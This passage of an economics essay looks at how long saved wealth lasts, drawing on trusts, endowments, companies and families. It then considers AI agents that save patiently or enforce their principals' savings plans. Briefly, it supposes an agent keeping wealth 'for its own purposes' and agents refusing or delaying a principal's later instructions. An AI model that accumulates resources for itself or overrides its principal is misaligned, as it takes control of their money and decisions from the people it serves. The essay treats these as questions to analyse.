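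The loans to craftsmen failed much sooner than the funds did. By 1836, Boston had lent out less than 6% of its money, and it made no loans after 1886. Apprenticeships were disappearing, and young craftsmen had trouble finding two citizens to guarantee their debts. The managers put most of the money with an insurance company instead, and after 1931 in a range of securities. Yenawine blames the managers in both cities for giving up on the loans and adds that courts had to intervene to stop abuses. But even perfectly loyal managers could not have kept lending to apprentices once apprenticeships had disappeared.

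The two funds had the same founder and nearly the same instructions, so management probably explains much of the difference between the cities. *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) reports that Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's by 1890, and that a Boston banker attributed this to his city's success in "keeping the politicians out". Philadelphia did better in the next century and had narrowed the gap to about two to one by 1990, so the funds' relative performance in the first century was a poor guide to the second.

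Living people also tried to get the money early. In 1958, the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the Boston trust 32 years ahead of schedule and give the fund to a technical school, if the court agreed. The school had a growing number of students and needed the money, and the city council and the mayor approved the transfer of the city's share. The court refused because it found that Franklin had wanted both to lend money to craftsmen and to give something to people in 1991. If the court had not enforced Franklin's plan, the trust would probably have ended then.

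Trustees can also fail by being too cautious. In 1822, John Adams, the second US president, set up a fund that the city of Quincy, Massachusetts, later managed for a girls' school. The city kept nearly all of it in fixed-income investments for more than 50 years, and the income it provided to the school fell behind inflation. Nonprofit Issues' *Trustee for Charity Must Invest Income-Only Fund for Growth* reports that a court ruled in 2014 that the city had failed in its duty.

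### Universities and foundations

Large university endowments have earned far more than Franklin's funds did. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the biggest American endowments had the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10% a year after inflation, while endowments below $100 million earned about 6%. Universities commonly spend 4% to 5% of an endowment's average value over the past few years each year. An endowment that spends 5% would grow by about 5% a year at the higher return and about 1% at the lower one.

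Those three decades were unusually good for investors, so the 10% is a poor forecast for a century. Gifts also make endowments appear to save more than they do. If an endowment earns 6% a year, spends 5% and receives gifts worth 2% of its value, it grows by 3%, but only a third of that growth comes from saving.

Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued about whether universities are patient savers. One thought that they save money to have influence far into the future. Another replied that endowments grow slowly and that universities last because their rankings hardly change. Both could be true, since a highly ranked university attracts donors and can afford to save what they give. An AI agent that inherited no such reputation would have to grow its wealth through investment alone.

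Large endowments have also attracted taxes. The US Congress began taxing the investment income of the richest private universities in 2017, and in 2025 it raised the top rate from 1.4% to 8%. An endowment that earns 10% a year and pays the top rate loses 0.8 percentage points of annual growth, so it can still grow quickly if the rate stays at 8%.

Congress has required charitable foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year since 1969, when it worried that they were holding on to their money. A foundation that earns 7%, pays out the current minimum of 5% and spends 0.5% on fees grows by 1.5% a year. If its return drops to 5%, it shrinks. Trammell and Patel note that foundations can largely get around the rule, and that it does not cover family trusts.

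Before this rule, someone could set up a charity that saved most of its income. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Oldfield v. Attorney General* (1914) concerned a charity that could spend only a little more than a fifth of its income and had to add the rest to its capital for ever. At a return of 5%, such a fund would grow by about 4% a year and multiply 2,500-fold in two centuries. The court accepted that the charity was valid, then considered whether anyone could interfere with the accumulation. A charity that never spends most of its money resembles the agent that never makes a widget, but outsiders can challenge the charity's saving in court.

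### Companies

A company has no natural lifespan, but half of all listed companies disappear within about ten years. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that their hazard rate was roughly constant, whatever their age. A half-life of ten years implies a hazard of about 6.9% a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a century. An AI agent whose successors each carried on 90% of its goal faced the same hazard in the earlier calculation.

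The constant rate is surprising, because an old company has more experience and more customers than a new one. Yet a listed company that has survived for fifty years is apparently as likely to disappear in the next year as one that has just listed. *This Is How Long Your Business Will Last, According to Science* (Iyengar, 2015) adds that it made no difference what a company did.

But many of these companies did not fail. The study counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths, and the owners of a company usually get paid when another company buys it. Suppose four fifths of the disappearances were sales at a fair price and the rest were total losses. The yearly risk of losing an investment in one company would then be about 1.4%, not 6.9%, and an investor who owned shares in hundreds of companies would hardly notice any single loss. The 6.9% figure matters to an agent that needs one particular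 company to continue, such as an AI agent that runs a company and wants to keep running it.

### Families

Heirs divide great family fortunes, and some heirs spend their share. A single undying owner doesn't face either loss. If parents split a fortune equally among three children and a generation lasts 30 years, each heir's share falls by 3.7% a year compared with a fortune that stays whole. Under the French rules, parents with three children could give their favourite at most half, which slows the decline in the favourite's share to 2.3% a year. Marriage can offset the division, because an heir and an equally rich spouse together have twice the heir's wealth.

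Trammell and Patel regard periodic splurges as an important limit on how long fortunes have lasted. If one heir every three generations spends half the fortune, its growth falls by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Dividing the fortune lowers growth by more than that, but a single reckless heir can spend everything.

Lists of the richest people change quickly, but a family can drop off them and still keep its fortune. Remington, a political scientist, points out that turnover on the Forbes lists is compatible with growing inequality, because the people at the top can own a larger share even if they are different people each year. The wealth needed to be at the top can also rise. In the United States, the threshold for the top 1% went from $1.9 million in 1982 to $3.8 million in 2012, after inflation. A family whose wealth stayed at $3 million in real terms would have dropped out of the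 top 1%, and a family at the threshold needed real growth of 2.3% a year to stay in.

Studies of surnames give a very different impression. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011 and found that families with the surnames of rich medieval taxpayers still tended to earn somewhat more. The economic historian Gregory Clark studied rare surnames in several countries and estimated that children inherit roughly three quarters of their parents' advantage or disadvantage in social status.

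Even by Clark's estimate, a family's advantage shrinks with each generation. If wealth followed the same pattern on a logarithmic scale, a family that started with 100 times the average would have about 32 times the average after one generation and three times after five. Its descendants would still be well off after 150 years, so a study of surnames would find persistence even though the family had dropped out of the top 400 fortunes. Status also includes education and occupation, which parents can pass on without any money. A patient saver would need its advantage to grow in each generation, and neither kind of study shows that this usually happens in families.

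### Failures that nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample. Franklin's trusts are well documented because he was famous and they lasted. Thellusson's will had many parallels at the time, but few people have heard of them, and most small trusts that ran out of money left no lawsuit for historians to study.

Suppose that 1,000 people each set up a fund in 1790, that every surviving fund grew by 4% a year, and that each had a 2% chance per year of being lost. Only about 18 would have been left in 1990. Someone who studied those 18 would report growth of 4% a year, but all 1,000 funds together would have grown by only 1.9% a year. If the economy grew by 3% a year, the funds as a group would have shrunk relative to it, even though each survivor had outgrown it.

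The opposite bias is also possible. Thellusson's trust became notorious because it failed so expensively, and it may have inspired the endless lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. A family whose trust had grown for two centuries would have good reason to avoid attention. The study of listed companies is more reliable in this respect because it includes firms that disappeared as well as survivors, but it covers only 60 years and only companies successful enough to sell shares to the public.

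### Which losses an AI agent could avoid

An AI agent would have no children to divide its money among and no heir who would rather spend it. It could also be a better trustee than many humans, if it had no reason to steal and knew not to leave a fund in bonds for 50 years. Boston's fund grew 1.4 points a year faster than Philadelphia's in their first long period. If management caused the whole difference, better trustees would make a fund four times as large after a century. Gaining this advantage would require an agent much more dependable than those that have run simulated businesses and real shops.

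Drift in purpose is harder to avoid. At the replacement rate assumed earlier, an agent would go through about 138 successors in 200 years. If each preserved 99% of its predecessor's goal, only a quarter of the original would remain. Perfect copying would create the problem Franklin's managers had, because an agent that insisted on lending to apprentices would have been useless by 1886. Someone has to decide what the founder would have wanted in a world the founder never imagined, and an agent free to make that decision could also change the plan.

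Good management would not have saved the monasteries from Henry VIII, and it might have made them a more attractive target. Mortmain laws, the Accumulations Act, the French inheritance rules and the minimum payout for foundations were all responses to wealth that other people expected an owner to keep from them. Thellusson's case is especially discouraging for a patient saver because Parliament acted based on a forecast, three years after his death, when his fund had barely begun to accumulate. Such forecasts would be easy to make about an AI agent known to have a very low discount rate, and people might limit it while it still owned very little.

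Franklin's funds met much less resistance. They were small, and the public knew that it would receive the money on a fixed date. When people tried to end the Boston trust early, they wanted to spend the money, not to stop the trust from becoming too powerful. People might tolerate an agent for just as long if it saved for its principal's grandchildren or its city, but it would have to hand over its fortune at the end. An agent that wanted to keep the money for its own purposes would look much more like Thellusson, and it would have no voters or relatives to defend it.

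## AI agents that hold their principals to long-term plans

A patient AI agent could change who gets rich, even if it owns nothing, by helping its principal carry out savings plans that the principal would otherwise abandon. Banks and employers already offer simpler help, such as locked accounts and automatic pension contributions. Studies of these schemes show how much more people save and how often they still give up.

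### Why people tie their own hands

Suppose a worker will receive $100 on Friday. She can spend it that evening or put it into a savings plan, where her employer will add $20. Her present bias, β, is 0.75, so any later benefit counts for three quarters of its value, and she doesn't discount in any other way. On Monday, both options lie in the future, so spending is worth $75 to her and saving $90, and she plans to save. On Friday, spending is worth the full $100 and saving still $90, so she spends the money.

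If she foresees this on Monday, she should be willing to pay up to $15 to lock the money away. If she is unaware of her bias, she expects to value saving at $120 on Friday, so she sees no need for a lock, even a free one.

Partly recognizing her present bias can leave her worse off than not recognizing it at all. Suppose she thinks her β is 0.8. She expects that on Friday she will value saving at $96 and spending at $100, so she agrees to a $5 fine for spending, which she thinks will be enough to make her save. But her β is actually 0.75, so on Friday saving is worth only $90 to her and spending is worth $95 after the fine, and she spends the money and pays the fine.

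John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found signs of this in a field experiment with people on low incomes. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for falling behind. The offer raised average bank savings a lot, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. People whose answers suggested they fully understood their bias were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. John suggests that clients who only partly understood their bias chose penalties too weak to keep them saving.

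People who know about their bias may still have little reason to pay for a way to commit themselves. In an example from Laibson (2018), an effort of e lowers well-being by e²/2 immediately and raises it by e later. Someone planning ahead would choose an effort of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Someone with a β of 0.75, who gives later benefits 75% of their full weight when acting, makes an effort of 0.75, for a net gain of 0.47. Committing to the plan would therefore add only about 0.03.

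A lock also removes flexibility. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, considers a chore that takes an hour and costs $5 for every day of delay. The hour costs the person anything from $0 to $40, depending on how busy they are that day. Someone with no present bias would wait for a day when the hour cost less than $20, and would pay about $15 in total on average. A present-biased person (β = 0.7) would hold out for a cheaper day and pay about $16. That is still less than the $20 average cost of a binding promise to do the chore on the first day, and a $5 charge for setting up the commitment would widen the gap. Laibson concludes that people may adopt commitment devices if they are free or nearly free.

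### Locked accounts in the Philippines

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* describes the best-known experiment on locked savings. In 2003, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They then offered 710 of them, selected at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but required documents as proof.

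Of those offered the account, 202 people (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered it had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to 81% of what clients had held at the start. Women whose survey answers showed impatience about the present but patience about the future were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, which suggests some of them knew they needed help. For men, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

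There is some doubt about the average gain. The researchers also sent marketers to encourage a third group to save in ordinary accounts. The group offered locked accounts saved 288 pesos more than the encouraged group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half the locked accounts received nothing after the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so a minority of clients produced most of the gain. However, people offered a locked account were more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings at all, by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points.

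The lock stopped clients from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any. They could have arranged automatic transfers into the account, yet only two of the 202 did, and many said they didn't use their other accounts regularly enough. Those who did save seemed happy with the arrangement. They left their money in place in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. J-PAL (2021), a research network that studies poverty, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of such products and found that no single design suits everyone.

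### Automatic saving

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed *Save More Tomorrow*, a programme in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension and can leave whenever they like. The sacrifice is still in the future when they sign up, so present bias doesn't discourage them from joining. At the first company to try the programme, 78% of those offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after four pay rises. The average saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income in 40 months. But employees chose whether to join, so some of those who did might have saved more anyway.

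Many American employers now enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically, and some also raise contributions every year unless the employee objects. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced such policies, comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The methods of earlier studies implied that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. After allowing for what happens in later years, the paper estimates an increase of 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

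The difference arose partly because employees who were not automatically enrolled began to save on their own. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and only 29% accepted the third. People changed jobs often, which put them back on the lowest contribution rate and could cost them part of their employer's contributions. When they left a job, they cashed out 42% of their pension balances.

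The same bias may explain both the early success and the later losses. *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) shows in a model that people with present bias save more when their employer enrols them, then spend some or all of the gain before they retire. Nine firms are a small sample, but data from much larger groups of workers also show frequent withdrawals.

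### What an AI agent could add

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to bring more investment in "commitment technology", because a family that wasted its fortune could no longer earn it back. They point to trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and note that AI agents may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are. They expect a growing share of income to go to families that use such arrangements.

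An agent could carry out a savings plan without being asked each time. Choi and colleagues identify job changes as a key weakness of the American pension system, and suggest carrying an employee's contribution rate over to the next job. An agent could do the paperwork and move the old balance before the worker was tempted to cash it out. But it would have to act at the right time. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise to do something "tomorrow morning" when they have no means of doing it. A promise to move $100 on Friday is reliable only if the agent also schedules the transfer. If it doesn't, the worker would be better off with a standing order.

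An agent could also notice when its principal is about to give in. To do this, it needs a model of how the principal discounts. Researchers who build such systems usually assume exponential discounting because the mathematics is easier, but this can lead to mistakes. Suppose an ordinary adult, with a k of 0.013 per day, values $100 in a year at $17 today. An agent that fitted an exponential curve to that valuation would expect them to value $80 in 60 days at $60, and so to turn down $50 today. In fact they would take the $50, and the agent would not step in because it had not predicted this.

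An agent could avoid missing moments when people need a nudge by assuming that they are more impatient than they are. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that nudges people towards a goal when a nearer distraction tempts them. One standard method would assume a constant discount rate of 1.3% a day for the person in the example. The paper proves that, in simple settings, an AI using this method always nudges people when they need it. But it would treat $100 in a year as worth less than $1 to them, so it would also nudge people who were going to wait anyway.

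Moore and colleagues derived a less extreme rate that also never misses a needed nudge and gives fewer unnecessary ones. When the AI had to learn about its surroundings as it went, this simplified model outperformed the correct hyperbolic one. The proof requires the AI to assume that its nudges work as well as possible. The experiments used only simulated people, and real users might switch off an agent that nudged them too often.

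Finally, an agent that controls an account could enforce a plan. It could hold the money until an agreed date, or check a hospital bill at midnight and release the money at once. It could also enforce better rules than a fixed deadline. In Laibson's example, the best rule is to do the chore on the first day when the hour it takes costs less than $20. He assumes that nobody can write this into a contract, because only the person knows how busy they are. An agent that could read the person's calendar might also know how busy they are.

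### Which instruction the agent should follow

An agent that obeys every new instruction can't hold its principal to anything. If the worker tells it on Monday to save the $100 and on Friday to release it, an obedient agent will release it. An agent that refuses takes a decision about her own money away from her, and she may have had a good reason to change her mind, such as a broken washing machine. *Commitment* software for phones, which holds people to limits on their use of apps, has a milder version of this problem. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes finding the right level of strictness as a universal challenge for such tools.

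Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, argues that even a perfectly faithful agent may serve the wrong version of its principal, because it sides with "whichever self holds the prompt". He proposes a charter of standing instructions that the latest order doesn't automatically override. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold, but at 11pm tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict instead of complying or refusing. For important decisions, it would also ask what had changed since the principal made the rule.

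Having to explain a change of plan would slow down a tired person, but somebody still has to decide whether the plan changes. If the agent accepts any explanation, a tempted principal can make one up, and if it judges the explanations, it is making the decision itself. Schrage also warns against a "frozen self", a person whose agent keeps holding them to old preferences. Earlier plans can be wrong, as Franklin's instructions about apprentices eventually were.

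A cooling-off period avoids some of these problems because the agent still obeys, but after a delay. Suppose the agent releases the money three days after the worker asks. On Friday, spending the money on Monday is worth $75 to her and saving it is worth $90, so she doesn't ask. If her washing machine has broken and an immediate repair is worth $150 to her, a repair on Monday is worth $112.50, so she does ask. The agent doesn't have to judge her reasons in either case.

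The table compares this with other arrangements, including a partial lock on half the money.

| Arrangement | Evening out, worth $100 | Repair, worth $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys at once | Spends the $100 | Pays today |
| Three-day delay | Saves the $100 | Pays on Monday |
| $15 fine for spending | Saves the $100 | Pays today, plus the fine |
| Half the money locked | Spends $50 and saves $50 | Has only $50 available |
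| Trust with no early withdrawals | Saves the $100 | Can't use the money |

A three-day delay would be too short to help the hyperbolic discounter from the first section much, since he switched to the $50 about 23 days before it was due. A trust is stricter, though its terms can let the trustee approve emergency payments. A human trustee then has to decide what counts as an emergency. The Philippine bank dealt with this by listing the exceptions in advance.

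All these arrangements are weaker if the principal can get money elsewhere. The worker could pay for her evening with a credit card and leave the $100 with the agent. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2020) finds that long contracts can remove nearly all the harm from present bias, even for people unaware of it. But commitment fails if firms can't offer exclusive contracts. A strict AI agent would likewise achieve little if its principal could switch to a more obedient agent.

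### Advice from an AI can make people less patient

An AI adviser might also weaken the patience it is supposed to support. *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Consumer Psychology*) found that people chose more impatiently when an AI advised them than when a human did. In the first experiment, as described in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from a travel specialist or a chatbot. Before the advice arrived, they chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot took the $30 more often and said that four weeks felt further away.

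Li and colleagues think this happens because people associate AI with speed, which makes a delay seem longer by comparison. The effect disappeared when they told participants that the AI took extra time to analyse the data. It also disappeared when the AI replied instantly instead of after 15 seconds, and when the later rebate had a calendar date, such as 17 October, rather than a delay of "one month". An agent that answered quickly and gave dates might therefore avoid the problem.

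In two other experiments, the AI led people to choose what would normally count as the more patient option. They preferred smaller weekly food payments for 15 weeks to larger ones for nine weeks, and shorter car loans with higher monthly payments to longer loans with lower ones. The AI seems to have made periods of time feel longer, which made people like long benefits more and long debts less. Customers of LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, also preferred shorter car loans, but they may differ from other borrowers in other ways.

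An AI adviser could therefore make people worse at waiting for a lump sum and better at paying off debts. The effect may matter less for an agent that moves money automatically on payday, since the principal doesn't have to think about the wait each month.

### Agents with a different patience from their principals

Keeping a principal to their own plan is different from giving them a more patient one. The principal in the earlier growth example wanted to spend 4% of their wealth each year. An agent that stopped them from spending 6% on impulse would be helping them do what they wanted. If it used its own discount rate and held them to 0.5%, it would be replacing their preferences with its own.

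But a principal might want an agent to deal with other people more patiently than the principal would. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which one AI agent bought goods from another. In most of them, the instructions gave each agent a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal lost 10% of its value with each extra round of bargaining. In theory, the more patient side gets better terms because it loses less by rejecting an offer and waiting. The stated discount factors did explain about 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents divided the gains.

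The discount factor stated in an agent's instructions doesn't have to match what delay really costs the principal. When each round cost sellers 30% of the deal's value, seven of the nine models earned the most for them if the instructions put the cost at only 10%. When each round cost sellers 10%, all nine models did best with the true figure. The results for buyers didn't follow such a simple rule, but when delay cost them 10% a round, five of the nine models did better if the instructions made the models less patient than their principals.

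Exaggerated patience can also waste time. The agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to the delay. Liang and Xu kept the other side's stated factor at 0.9 when they tested these changes, and both agents knew each other's factors. If both principals exaggerated, their agents might simply hold out longer.

### Who would gain

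If principals came to save as much as their AI agents would, the agents would never overtake them in wealth, even if the law let agents keep what they earned. The table uses the earlier example, in which the principal starts with $990,000 and the agent with $10,000, and shows what happens if the principal's spending falls towards the agent's 0.5% a year. It also compares the principal with a neighbour who starts with the same wealth, has no agent and keeps spending 4% a year.

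| Principal spends each year | Years until the agent has half | Principal's wealth after 50 years, compared with the neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of wealth | 131 | the same |
| 2% of wealth | 306 | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.5% of wealth | never | 5.8 times as much |

Few principals would want to cut their spending from 4% to 0.5%, because their first year's spending would fall from $39,600 to $4,950 and their annual spending would take 59 years to catch up with the neighbour's. Even if they cut it only to 2%, they would spend less each year than the neighbour for about 35 years.

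The pension studies suggest that the changes would be smaller in practice. For a worker on a steady $50,000, saving an extra 0.6% of income for 40 years at a 5% return would add about $36,000, and saving an extra 2.6% would add about $157,000. An agent that prevented withdrawals and kept up contributions between jobs might get some workers closer to the higher figure. Their lead over workers without such an agent would be smaller than that if those workers started saving on their own, as many did in the nine firms.

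The gap would also depend on who uses such agents. In the Philippine experiment, clients with some college education were more likely to open a locked account, and women from the poorest and richest households were less likely to open one than women from households in between. Cheap AI agents could make commitment available to people who can't afford a lawyer and a trust, but an agent couldn't lock away savings for someone who has no money left at the end of the month.
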